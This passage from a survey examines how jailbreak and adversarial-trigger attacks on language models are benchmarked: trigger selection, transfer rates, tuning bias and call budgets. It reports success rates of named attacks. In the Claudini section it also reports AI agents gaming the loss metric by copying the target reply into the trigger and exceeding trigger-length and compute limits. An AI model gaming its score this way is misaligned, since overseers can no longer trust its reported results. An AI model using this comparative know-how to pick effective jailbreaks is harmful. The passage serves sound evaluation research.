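| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 70% | 90% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 66% | 40% | 78% | 80% |

IRIS leads by 16 to 26 points on every target when one chosen trigger is used, but SCAV leads on every target when success with any of the 50 triggers counts. SCAV's leads are too small to conclude that it is better (2 points is a single request), but IRIS's large lead disappears. SCAV's triggers apparently work on more varied requests, which helps only an attacker who can try many triggers.

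Any-of-K rates also become less useful for comparing methods as they approach 100%. *SALSA* reports 98.6% on Llama-2-13B-Chat with N = 100, where N appears to be the number of triggers tried per request. If so, and if successes were independent, triggers that each worked only about 4% of the time would reach that figure. An older method scored 99% on the same target, and the 0.4-point difference is smaller than SALSA's reported standard deviation of 1.1 points. That standard deviation comes from five seeds that changed only which triggers the generator sampled. The team did not retrain the generator, so the figure leaves out variation between training runs.

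### The 2023 transfer table

The transfer table that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 mixes several of these rates. The row for triggers optimised on Vicuna models gives the better of two triggers' results on each target, so its 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 31.7% on PaLM-2 may come from different triggers.

With 388 test prompts, the better of two equally good triggers would score only about 1.4 points above its true rate through luck in the prompts. Real differences between seeds could inflate the result much more. If triggers varied as much on a transfer target as they did on Llama2-7B-Chat in Meade and colleagues' replication, where the standard deviation was 20 points, the better of two would score about 11 points above the average trigger.

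The Vicuna row has an advantage because it had two chances, while the Vicuna and Guanaco row comes from a single trigger. This advantage could easily account for the Vicuna row's 5-point lead on GPT-4.

In the ensemble row, a request counts as a success if any of four prompts works: the three individual triggers or all three joined into one. The next table compares the ensemble's success rate with that of the best single prompt and with the rate we would expect if the four prompts succeeded independently. The expected rate is usually a range because the paper doesn't give the weaker Vicuna trigger's success rate, which could be anywhere from zero to the stronger one's.

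| Target | Best single prompt | Any of four | Any of four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 86.6% | 93–95% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 46.9% | 65–77% |
| Claude 1 | 38.4% | 47.9% | 63–64% |
| Claude 2 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3% |
| PaLM-2 | 36.1% | 66.0% | 63–74% |

On the GPT and Claude models, the ensemble's success rate is lower than it would be if the prompts succeeded independently, so the prompts tended to work on the same requests. PaLM-2 is the exception, but each prompt gets eight responses on that model, so an attacker has up to 32 chances per request, compared with four on the other models.

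The paper's introduction gives the ensemble figures of 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude without explaining that the ensemble allows four prompts per request. The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4, 46.9% in the table and 53.6% in the overview of results. In the chart for open models, the main bars show averages over the triggers according to the caption, but the maximum of three according to the text. The average and the maximum could differ greatly for any target on which the three triggers performed unevenly.

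### The stopping step as a choice

A single run also produces a trigger at every step, and the team could report any of them. In Zou and colleagues' run with four source models, transfer to closed models peaked about halfway through the search and then fell.

The loss on the source models could not have identified that point, because it was no higher later, when transfer was getting worse. Finding the peak required testing triggers from different steps on other models. If the final results use those same models, the reported peak is the best test-set result from up to 500 triggers. Neighbouring triggers differ by at most one token, so they amount to far fewer than 500 independent attempts, but the result is still biased upward.

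Zou and colleagues avoided this problem in their main table by keeping the trigger with the lowest loss after 500 steps. They note that stopping earlier might have improved their single-trigger results. To claim that improvement, a team should choose the stopping step on separate models and then test it on the targets. The same applies to choosing source models. A second chart in the paper compares several sets of source models by their average success on closed models, and picking the best set from that chart would mean tuning on the targets.

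Stopping at a threshold causes a similar bias. *LARGO* (2025) optimises one trigger for many requests. It checks the trigger at every epoch on "test queries" that are separate from the training requests, and uses a success threshold to decide when to stop. These queries therefore serve as validation data, and a final rate measured on them would be too high. Suppose a trigger's true success rate stays at 30% for ten epochs, and the search stops as soon as the trigger succeeds on at least 20 of 50 queries. If the results at each epoch are independent, the search has a 59% chance of stopping within those ten epochs and reporting a rate of 40% or more.

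### Choosing with the target's responses

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker makes no calls to the target model until the trigger is final. Choosing the best of 50 triggers by testing each on 50 requests takes 2,500 target calls. The attacker is then trying candidates on the target and keeping what works, as query-based attacks do, but with only one round of selection.

Those calls can be hard to make in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, decided not to test the most advanced commercial models because providers can automatically ban an account after only a handful of adversarial prompts. An attacker with one finished trigger faces much less of this risk than one who needs thousands of responses to choose one.

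Huang and colleagues define the best trigger separately for each pair of source and target models, so in their first experiments the choice depends on the target's responses. For the commercial models, they choose a trigger on 50 requests and test it on 50 others. They describe the attacker as calling the target only once per request, but their formula doesn't specify which model's responses decide the choice. If they use the target's responses, the attacker has made 2,500 calls before the test begins.

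Huang and colleagues' separate test requests do account for luck in which requests were used to choose the trigger. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, they report that the trigger for GPT-4o succeeded on 82% of the requests used to choose it and 76% of the new ones. We would expect a drop after selection, but with 50 requests in each group, the 6-point difference could also be chance.

People can also use the target's responses to adjust an attack by hand. After the automated tests on GPT-3.5, one member of the 2023 team reworded the failed requests, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and nearly all then succeeded. This shows that the remaining refusals were fragile, but the result isn't a transfer rate, because the person knew which requests had failed.

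### One strong trigger among fifty

The 2024 abstract of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported that the best of 50 GCG triggers made on Llama-2 worked on 92% of harmful requests to that model. The full 2025 paper gives 88%. The team searched for each trigger using a single request, then tested it on all 50 requests. When each trigger was used only on its own request, the success rate was 34%.

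Luck can't explain a gap of that size, because if all 50 triggers had a true rate of 34%, the best observed rate would be about 49%. The chosen trigger also worked on 80% of a new set of toxic requests. Some triggers clearly work on most requests to Llama-2, and a search on a single request can find one.

Huang and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of the triggers they found with GCG are universal. When they repeated the searches with ten random seeds, the success of individual triggers varied widely, and different requests produced the best trigger each time. Some requests still tended to produce better triggers than others, so the variation wasn't all due to the seed.

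The paper leaves unclear what one run of GCG typically achieves. According to the text, the average trigger, tried on all requests, did better than triggers used only on their own request, which would put it above 34% on Llama-2. But an appendix table gives an average of 1.37 for Llama-2, with no units. If that means 1.37 requests out of 50, the average trigger worked on less than 3% of requests. The two figures may cover different sets of triggers.

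Other studies also found large differences between triggers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made 100 GCG triggers, each for one request, and picked one that worked well on a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. The researchers had wanted to study more triggers and models, but had trouble finding triggers that were universal and transferred. The triggers that Ben-Tov and colleagues made on Gemma2-2B also varied widely in strength. Testing each one on 741 requests keeps the standard error below 2 points, so nearly all of the variation is real.

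"Run 50 searches and keep the best" is still a perfectly good method, if that is what the team says it is testing. At the 2023 settings, 50 searches on one request and one model need

50 × 256,000 = 12.8 million evaluations,

which is also the maximum for one search on 25 requests and two models. If 5% of searches produced a strong trigger, a single search would usually fail, but a batch of 50 would contain at least one strong trigger 92% of the time. To measure the reliability of the whole method, a team would have to repeat the batch several times, choose a trigger from each on validation data, and report how the chosen triggers perform. One batch shows only that the method can work.

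Selecting the best trigger can only raise the success rate, so a low rate after selection is more informative. Huang and colleagues also tried GCG triggers from five source models on commercial targets, again keeping the best of 50 from each source. The best triggers succeeded on 50% to 92% of requests on GPT-3.5, but on no more than 6% on GPT-4o and 2% on GPT-4. So none of the 250 triggers worked on more than three of the 50 requests on GPT-4o, which is strong evidence that ordinary GCG triggers from these small models hardly transferred to it.

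### Separating prompts and models

To avoid these biases, a transfer study needs to divide both its prompts and its models into three groups.

| Stage | Prompts | Models | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Training | Source | Which tokens to swap |
| Selection | Validation | Validation | Which seed, step and trigger to keep |
| Final test | Test | Target | Nothing |

The team must divide both the prompts and the models into validation and test sets. Otherwise they could choose a trigger because it suits the target model, if they divided only the prompts, or because it suits the test prompts, if they divided only the models. The validation models must also differ from the source models, since a trigger that has overfitted the source models will still perform well on them.

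Near-duplicate requests should stay in the same group. AdvBench has many, and a random split would separate some of them. Closely related models need similar care. Choosing a trigger on one version of a model and testing it on the next is a legitimate experiment, but it measures transfer for an attacker who already has access to a close relative of the target.

In some published results, success rates fall from one set of data to the next. Liu and colleagues, who start new searches from existing triggers, report success rates of 65.9% on validation prompts and 52.2% on test prompts for Llama 2 Chat, and 95.1% and 90.6% for OpenChat-3.5. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024) describes a competition entry that scored 75% to 90% on Llama 2 in the team's own tests and 60% to 75% in the organisers' online evaluation. Selection may explain only part of these gaps, because the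 second set of prompts may have been harder, and the organisers may have judged responses differently.

Selection can also distort studies of defences. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ran GCG on Llama2-7B-Chat and kept the three triggers with the highest success rates on AdvBench. Triggers chosen for their success on an original model will tend to do worse on any altered version of it. If a compressed model resists them better, some of the apparent improvement may come from this selection.

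Two papers from 2026 separate tuning from testing. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, the HarmBench experiments use 80 validation prompts to fit the gradient predictor and 320 other prompts to measure success. The attacks run directly on the models being tested, so the study needs no separate validation models, and its results don't measure transfer.

Chen and colleagues go further. They train a small language model to change words in a request instead of adding a trigger. They use one set of prompts for training, 50 others to choose a checkpoint (a saved state of the model), and a further 100 to choose the attack settings, then report final results on AdvBench. The training uses Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, while the final targets are Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. This isn't a pure transfer attack, because the trained attacker still calls the target about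 17 to 34 times per request.

Their results also show that a clean split between validation and evaluation prompts doesn't guarantee a good choice. Four checkpoints tied on validation, each leaving 68% of responses safe, but on the evaluation prompts the share of safe responses ranged from 2% to 22%. With 50 validation prompts, a score of 68% has a standard error of 6.6 points, so checkpoints of different strength can easily tie. Telling a trigger that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time takes about 180 prompts per trigger, if each is tested on its own prompts and the difference must be twice its standard error.

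## How unequal hyperparameter tuning changes the ranking of attacks

Hyperparameters are the settings of a trigger search, such as its batch size and number of steps. A team that invents an attack normally adjusts these until its own method works well, but often runs older attacks at the default settings from the original paper or code. This gives the new method an advantage unrelated to its algorithm.

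Suppose two methods are equally good, and the success rate of each varies around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, depending on the settings. One team tries 20 random settings for its own method and keeps the best, which will have a success rate of about

30% + 1.87 × 10 points = 49%.

If the team runs the rival at one typical setting, the rival gets 30%. Both figures could be accurate on new prompts, and the team would still report a 19-point lead for a method that is no better. Separate test prompts remove the inflation that comes from choosing among finished triggers, but not the bias from unequal tuning.

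An attack's default settings are usually better than random ones because they were chosen after some tuning. But that tuning was for the original models, prompts and trigger lengths, and a later comparison may change all of these.

### GCG and AutoPrompt at identical settings

In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and gave both methods the same batch size, shortlist, trigger length and number of steps. Using identical settings seems like an easy way to avoid unequal tuning.

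The best-known result comes from a part of AdvBench where the model must output an exact harmful string. The table also includes results for harmful requests, for which any real attempt to comply counted as a success.

| Test | Vicuna-7B: GCG / AutoPrompt | Llama2-7B-Chat: GCG / AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, one search per string | 88% / 25% | 57% / 3% |
| Requests, one search per request | 99% / 95% | 56% / 45% |
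| One trigger, on its 25 training requests | 100% / 96% | 88% / 36% |
| The same trigger, on 100 new requests | 98% / 98% | 84% / 35% |

At these settings, GCG is much better at making Vicuna-7B output an exact string. Each method ran 100 separate searches, and the 63-point gap between them is more than ten times its standard error, which is too large to be luck.

The advantage depends heavily on the task. On requests to Vicuna-7B the two methods are nearly level, probably because the task is easy enough that both come close to the maximum. The large gap on new requests to Llama2-7B-Chat, 84% against 35%, compares just one trigger from each method. In Meade and colleagues' replication, GCG's success rates for this model had a standard deviation of 20 points between triggers. If AutoPrompt's triggers vary as much, the difference between two single triggers has a standard deviation of 28 points,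 so the 49-point gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

The shared settings also suit GCG better, because AutoPrompt draws its batch of 512 from only the 256 swaps at one position. If both methods sample at random with replacement, a GCG batch contains about 487 different swaps and an AutoPrompt batch about 221. More than half of AutoPrompt's evaluations would then repeat triggers already scored in the same step. A longer shortlist, or a smaller batch with more steps, would waste less of AutoPrompt's computation.

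Zou and colleagues don't describe tuning either method. Their experiment shows that GCG performs better with this configuration, but not how much of its lead would remain if each method were tuned separately.

### Tuning the published attacks

*Claudini* includes a much larger test. It ran 100 trials of Bayesian search on each of 25 published attacks, using the tool Optuna. Bayesian search uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. All tuning used one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and every attack had the same compute budget. The researchers then ran the 12 best tuned attacks on new forced replies, on Qwen and four other models.

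Each forced reply consisted of ten random tokens, and the prompt contained only a 15-token trigger. Random replies test how well a method searches, because the method can't exploit what a reply means. The researchers also removed components that only make sense for overcoming refusals, such as a term in the TAO attack that penalises refusals. A method that ranks poorly here could therefore still be good at the task it was built for.

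The score is the token-forcing loss, so lower is better. The paper defines it as a sum over the ten tokens, but the reported values are presumably averages per token, because they are too small to be sums. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 in total, while most values in the results are below 15. If they are averages, a loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each token of the forced reply, and a loss of 3.26 to about 4%. Neither figure measures how often an attack would succeed.

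The table gives the loss at default settings and after tuning for eight of the 12 attacks. The last column averages the published results for the four models not used in tuning.

| Attack | All five models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 → 2.97 | 4.05 → 2.47 | 3.02 → 3.10 |
| TAO | 3.26 → 3.46 | 5.16 → 5.55 | 2.79 → 2.94 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 → 2.51 | 4.04 → 2.24 | 3.27 → 2.58 |
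| AttnGCG | 3.76 → 3.68 | 6.11 → 5.91 | 3.17 → 3.12 |
| MAC | 3.85 → 2.74 | 6.18 → 4.36 | 3.27 → 2.33 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 → 3.20 | 6.58 → 5.34 | 3.21 → 2.66 |
| GCG | 4.43 → 3.26 | 7.62 → 5.32 | 3.63 → 2.75 |
| ADC | 4.47 → 6.03 | 8.62 → 5.24 | 3.43 → 6.23 |

At default settings, seven attacks beat plain GCG. After tuning, GCG's loss of 3.26 is lower than the default results of five of those seven, including I-GCG at 3.43. It equals TAO's default result and nearly matches that of I-GCG-LSGM, the best of all 33 attacks at default settings. A team that tuned only GCG could therefore have presented it as a new attack that matched the best in the field, without changing the algorithm.

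Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The results for GCG and I-GCG have standard deviations of about 1 to 2 on any one model. If there were ten forced replies per model, for instance, the difference between two five-model averages would have a standard error of about 0.3. GCG's gain of 1.17 would then be about four standard errors, while tuned GCG's lead of 0.17 over untuned I-GCG could easily be chance.

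When every attack is tuned, GCG drops back behind I-GCG, MAC, I-GCG-LSGM and MC-GCG. At least some of the later work therefore seems to have improved on GCG's algorithm. But the order changes a lot. MAC, which smooths the gradient over successive steps, moves from fifth to second in the table, and TAO falls from second to sixth.

In the same data, AutoPrompt's average loss at default settings was 9.24, against 4.43 for GCG, and GCG did better on all five models. AutoPrompt ranked high enough to be among the 25 attacks that the researchers tuned, but its tuned version didn't make the final 12. The largest cut in average loss from tuning was 29%, for MAC, and AutoPrompt would need a cut of 52% to equal untuned GCG. GCG would probably still beat AutoPrompt if both were tuned fairly, though the gap might not stay at 63 points.

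### When tuning overfits

A hyperparameter search can overfit, just as a search over tokens can. In the Bayesian search, the loss on the training replies kept falling while the loss on new replies stalled. For I-GCG-LSGM, tuning lowered the training loss on Qwen from 3.78 to 1.70. The loss on new replies, also on Qwen, fell by 1.6, about three quarters as much. Tuning brought no improvement on the other four models, where the average loss rose slightly.

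Some of the lost improvement is probably luck. If the settings made no difference, and chance alone gave each trial's average loss a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 100 independent trials would still have a loss about 1.25 below the average. That apparent gain would disappear on new replies. Scoring each trial on more forced replies would reduce the effect of chance but take more compute.

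Tuned settings can also work well on one model and badly on others. Tuning reduced the loss of ADC, which adjusts weighted blends of tokens instead of swapping whole ones, from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen. On Llama-2-7B, its loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC had the lowest loss of any method before tuning, at 0.27, but its loss rose to 1.27 afterwards. Using this "tuned baseline" on a model other than Qwen would have made ADC look much worse than using its default settings.

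Tuning a competing attack's hyperparameters can make it perform worse, so tuning doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. For three of the 12 attacks in *Claudini*, the default settings had a lower average loss than the tuned ones. The tuning has to use models similar to those in the final test, and a team should compare the tuned attack with its defaults on validation data.

### Did the agents and the Bayesian search get equal effort?

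*Claudini* compares these tuned attacks with new ones written by AI agents. The two best attacks from Claude Opus 4.6 had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for tuned I-GCG, the best of the older attacks. But on Llama-2-7B, those two attacks had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, no better than untuned GCG at 4.15 and well behind tuned GCG at 3.05.

The paper gives both sides 100 experiments, but these bought different things.

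| | AI agent | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 100 in total | 100 for each of 25 attacks |
| Models used for development | Three | One |
| What it could change | Code and settings | Settings only |
| Results it could learn from | Those of 33 existing attacks and all its own | Earlier trials of the same attack |

The Bayesian search had 25 times as many experiments as the agent, but the agent's search involved more effort by almost any other measure. For example, the agent could read and write unlimited text between experiments. One run by another agent, GPT-5.5, used 260 million tokens.

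The extra development models don't explain the whole lead. By its sixth experiment, when it had worked only on Qwen, the Claude agent already had a lower training loss than the Bayesian search ever reached. On the two models that neither side had used in development, the agent's two best attacks had average losses of 0.54 and 1.09, while tuned MAC and I-GCG averaged 1.62 and 1.94.

The Claude agent did much better when it had the full library of older attacks and their results, reaching a training loss of 0.12, compared with 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access. One of its two best attacks combined ADC with a gradient adjustment from I-GCG-LSGM, and the agent tried dozens of versions of this combination that differed only in their settings. The Bayesian search was not used to tune this new algorithm, and doing so would help separate the effect of the algorithm from the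 effect of the agent's tuning.

Agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the search. The trigger was longer than the forced reply, so GPT-5.5 put the reply itself into the starting text. This attack had a loss of 0.04 on new replies, the lowest of any agent's attack on Qwen. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison and told the agent to stop using the trick. Testing on held-out data couldn't reveal this shortcut, because it works equally well for any reply of that length.

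In a run on a different task, a Claude agent that had run out of real improvements lengthened its triggers beyond the fixed limit and searched over random seeds. It also started new searches from the best trigger of an earlier run, which made the compute limit largely ineffective. The training loss fell sharply, but performance on held-out prompts did not improve. Human researchers can make all of these changes too, and describing them only as "tuning" in a paper would hide them.

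### The expected best score

A single tuned result doesn't show how much tuning it took. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by plotting the expected best score against the number of random hyperparameter settings tried.

To estimate the curve, a team tries N random settings and sorts their scores upwards as v₁, v₂, …, v_N. The expected best score after n trials is

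sum over i of v_i × [(i/N)^n − ((i−1)/N)^n].

The bracket is the probability that v_i is the best of n draws from the N scores, with repeats allowed. One draw is no higher than v_i with probability i/N, so all n draws are with probability (i/N)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n are no higher than v_{i−1} leaves the probability that v_i is the maximum. For a loss, where lower is better, the same calculation works with the scores sorted from highest to lowest.

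Suppose method B scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 at four random settings. After one trial the expected score is the plain average, 25. After four it is

(10 × 1 + 20 × 15 + 30 × 65 + 40 × 175) / 256 = 36.2.

Now suppose method A is less sensitive to its settings and scores 28, 30, 32 and 34.

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 32.9 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 36.2 |

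Method A is better for anyone who will try one or two settings, and method B is better for anyone who will try more. The table also shows how papers come to contradict each other when researchers tune their own method but leave the baseline at its default settings. If B's inventors give B four trials and A one, they can expect B to win by 36.2 to 31.0. If A's inventors give A four trials and B one, they can expect A to win by 33.2 to 25.0.

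*Show Your Work* found such a crossing in real data. On a task of sorting film reviews into five grades, a simple statistical classifier had the higher expected accuracy for up to about 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more. For an earlier comparison of four models, the paper also estimated that matching the published scores took about two tuning trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the newly proposed model. These estimates depend on guesses about the range of settings, but they suggest default-baseline bias.

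Readers usually can't check for unequal hyperparameter tuning. *Show Your Work* sampled 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that the formula tends to underestimate the best score because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. In the example for method B, four draws with repeats miss the score of 40 about a third of the time. Drawing without repeats gives an expected best of 40 after four trials, and Tang and colleagues proved that this version is unbiased. They also simulated a case with 25 trials in which the original formula ranked two models wrongly.

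Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased version varies more from one set of trials to the next. In their tests, its estimates were further from the true value on average, and it picked the worse of two models more often. They still recommend the original formula. The choice matters most at the right-hand end of the curve, where n is close to N. With 100 trials, the two versions gave nearly the same results, so a team can largely avoid the dispute by running many more trials than it needs to plot.

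Both versions assume independent random settings, but each of the 100 trials in a Bayesian search depends on those before it. A comparable curve for *Claudini* would require either tuning with random settings or repeating the whole Bayesian search several times and averaging the best score so far at each trial.

Giving each attack the same number of tuning trials can also be unfair. People who have used an attack for years may know which settings are worth trying, while the inventors of a new attack have to search a much wider range. *Show Your Work* acknowledges this problem and says there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. A trial may also take far more computation for one attack than for another, but that is a separate question about the budget of the attack itself.

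### Rankings of image attacks under matched settings

Researchers who study transfer between image classifiers have had the same problem for longer. In their attacks, they use a source model to find small changes to an image's pixels that they hope will make other models misclassify it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 of these attacks and judged only about half of the comparisons in earlier papers to be fair.

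Several of the attacks alter the image at random before computing the gradient, so the result depends less on the details of one model. DI (2019) resizes and pads the image, while VT (2021) adds noise. An attack can also average the gradient over many altered copies. Papers on later attacks often used many copies for their own method but one for DI.

In a transfer test from one standard classifier to another, VT succeeded 68.6% of the time with 20 copies, and DI succeeded 65.4% of the time with one. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, 8 points more than VT. DI and TI, the two oldest of the five attacks in this group, did best at every number of copies Zhao and colleagues used, and the newest, Admix, did poorly. However, they tested only the core technique of each attack, and some of the original papers combined several techniques.

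Running every attack for the same number of steps can also favour one kind of attack. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks that smooth the gradient over time reach their best transfer within ten steps and may then get worse, while other kinds are still improving. Stopping them all after ten steps gives the faster attacks an advantage even though the settings are identical, much as GCG had an advantage over AutoPrompt.

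Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, implemented more than 30 image attacks and tested them on 25 models. They chose settings on 500 validation images, separate from the 5,000 test images. When they gave a simple baseline the same random alterations and the same number of gradient computations as VT and two similar attacks, the baseline beat all three. Most of the three attacks' improvement seems to have come from averaging gradients over randomly altered images, rather than from the ideas the original papers credited.

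They also changed the optimiser, the part of the attack that turns gradients into changes to the image. Many newer attacks are additions that work with any optimiser but had often been tested only with a simple one. The table shows the average accuracy of the target models, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Addition | With a simple optimiser | With a stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
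| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |

NAA lowers accuracy by 19 points when added to the simple optimiser but makes no difference when added to the stronger one, and FIA makes the stronger optimiser's attack weaker. The stronger optimiser alone beats the simple one combined with any of the additions. Some additions still help the stronger optimiser. For example, adding SE, an attack designed for vision transformers, lowers accuracy from 36.6% to 18.6% when the source model is DeiT-B.

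The rankings also proved fragile in other re-tests. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* tested 12 image attacks on 18 models of four types and found that the attacks ranked differently when the targets included more than one type. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) still found published attacks that failed to beat established baselines under the same set-up.

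These image studies measure transfer, while *Claudini* measures the loss on the model under attack. For text triggers the two can diverge, as they did late in the 2023 run with four source models. Settings that minimise the source loss could therefore be poor for transfer, and the ranking of the tuned attacks in *Claudini* might change again if someone tuned and ranked them by their success on other models.

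## Giving competing attacks the same budget

Even when two attacks are tuned equally well, comparing them is unfair if one gets more computation. Giving both the same number of steps doesn't fix this, because a step is one round of an attack's search, and rounds vary enormously in how much computation they use. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, estimated the computation in one step of each of five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The last column below multiplies the FLOPs per step by the largest number of steps they allowed.

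| Attack | How it searches | FLOPs per step | Steps | Whole search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten prompts | 1.6 × 10^15 | 100 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | Runs GCG with feedback from a judge | 1.4 × 10^15 | 250 | 3.5 × 10^17 |
| GCG | Swaps trigger tokens | 3.3 × 10^14 | 250 | 8.3 × 10^16 |
| BEAST | Builds a trigger token by token | 2.2 × 10^14 | 40 | 8.8 × 10^15 |
| PAIR | Has another model rewrite the request | 9.7 × 10^13 | 20 | 1.9 × 10^15 |

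If every attack ran for 100 steps, AutoDAN would use 16 times as much computation as PAIR. The amount of computation per step can also vary within one algorithm. A GCG step scored 512 candidates in 2023, but 128 in the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues.

### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Rounds of search | The cost of each round | Handwritten templates have no steps |
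| Target calls | Access to the model under attack | Searches on other models, length of replies | Papers define a call differently |
| Attacker-model calls | Work by a model that writes prompts | The size of that model, calls to judges and filters | Nobody can count them for prompts copied from elsewhere |
| FLOPs | Total computation | How often the attacker contacts the target | Outsiders don't know the size of closed models |
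| Wall time | How long the attacker waits | Quality of the hardware and code | Results from different machines don't compare |

A target call, as used so far, is one generated response, so a GCG search followed by a single reply makes one call. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, instead counts each forward pass through the model as a query, and a full GCG search has about 256,000 of those. Two papers could therefore report numbers of "queries" for the same run that differ by five orders of magnitude.

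FLOP counts also depend on conventions. A program can save a lot of computation by storing its results for the unchanging part of a prompt and reusing them for every candidate. Beyer and colleagues take these savings into account, but *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out of at least one comparison. The paper also drops BEAST's usual one-minute time limit, because it made BEAST impossible to compare with the other attacks. Under that limit, BEAST would get more tries on a faster machine.

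### Eleven attacks with the same number of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes calls to the target model the main budget, for three reasons. Every black-box attack has to call the target, whereas only some use an attacker model or gradients. Calls are scarce because providers limit access through quotas, abuse detection and account suspensions. And anyone running an attack can count its calls, even on a closed model.

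They compared 11 attacks. Three use fixed handwritten templates: DeepInception sets the request inside nested fictional scenes, CipherChat encodes it, and CodeAttack presents it as a programming task. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request and tries again. The other seven use an attacker model. They are PAIR, AutoDAN and five more:

- TAP grows and prunes a tree of rewrites.
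- ReNeLLM rewrites the request and embeds it in another task.
- GPTFuzzer mutates a pool of templates.
- AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies that work and reuses them.
- Rainbow Teaming mutates an archive of varied attacks.

For each request, an attack may make up to B target calls and stops at its first success. Refusals, blocked replies and warm-up attempts all count, and so does each reply in a batch. With n requests, the two main measures are

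ASR@B = (number of requests with a success in the first B calls) / n

ATC_B = (sum of calls used on all requests) / n

ATC stands for average target calls. If the attack never succeeds on a request, that request uses all B calls in the budget. Suppose an attack succeeds on three of four requests, at calls 1, 3 and 8, and fails on the fourth request. Then ASR@5 is 50%, ASR@10 is 75%, and ATC at a budget of 10 is (1 + 3 + 8 + 10) / 4 = 5.5.

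The second measure follows from the first. An attack makes call number b + 1 on a request only if the first b calls failed, so

ATC_B = sum of (1 − ASR@b) for b = 0 to B − 1, with ASR@0 = 0.

The average number of calls to the target model is the area above the curve of success rate against call budget, so readers can calculate it from any paper that publishes the whole curve.

He et al. found that the budget can decide which attack looks better. On 200 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP had a higher ASR than Best-of-N at 5 calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one at 100 calls (91.5% vs. 96.0%). If we treat the two sets of results as independent, TAP's lead at 5 calls is about 3.5 standard errors and Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is 1.9, so TAP's lead is much more certain. But the same reversal appears in averages over five target models and a different set of 100 requests. The table gives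 ASR in per cent.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 60.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
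| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

PAIR's rank changes with the budget, from last at one call to third at five and sixth at 100, but ReNeLLM ranks first throughout. Rankings also depend on the target model. In the 200-request test, TAP still led Best-of-N at 100 calls on GPT-4o, 85.0% to 54.5%, but trailed it on gpt-oss-120b, 22.5% to 71.0%.

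The columns for small budgets probably understate how well some attacks work. He and colleagues ran each attack with one configuration and took the results for every budget from the same runs. AutoDAN-Turbo uses some of its calls for warm-up rounds, which an attacker limited to five calls would shorten or skip. A fairer comparison at five calls would run each attack with settings chosen for that budget.

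Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report that the ranking of DeepInception and an attack that rewrites the request also reversed when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. They recommend giving every attack the same number of responses.

### What a limit on target calls leaves out

He and colleagues recorded calls to the attacker model separately. The next table shows how many calls some attacks needed to reach two success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the smallest sufficient limit on target calls, then the average number of attacker-model calls per request.

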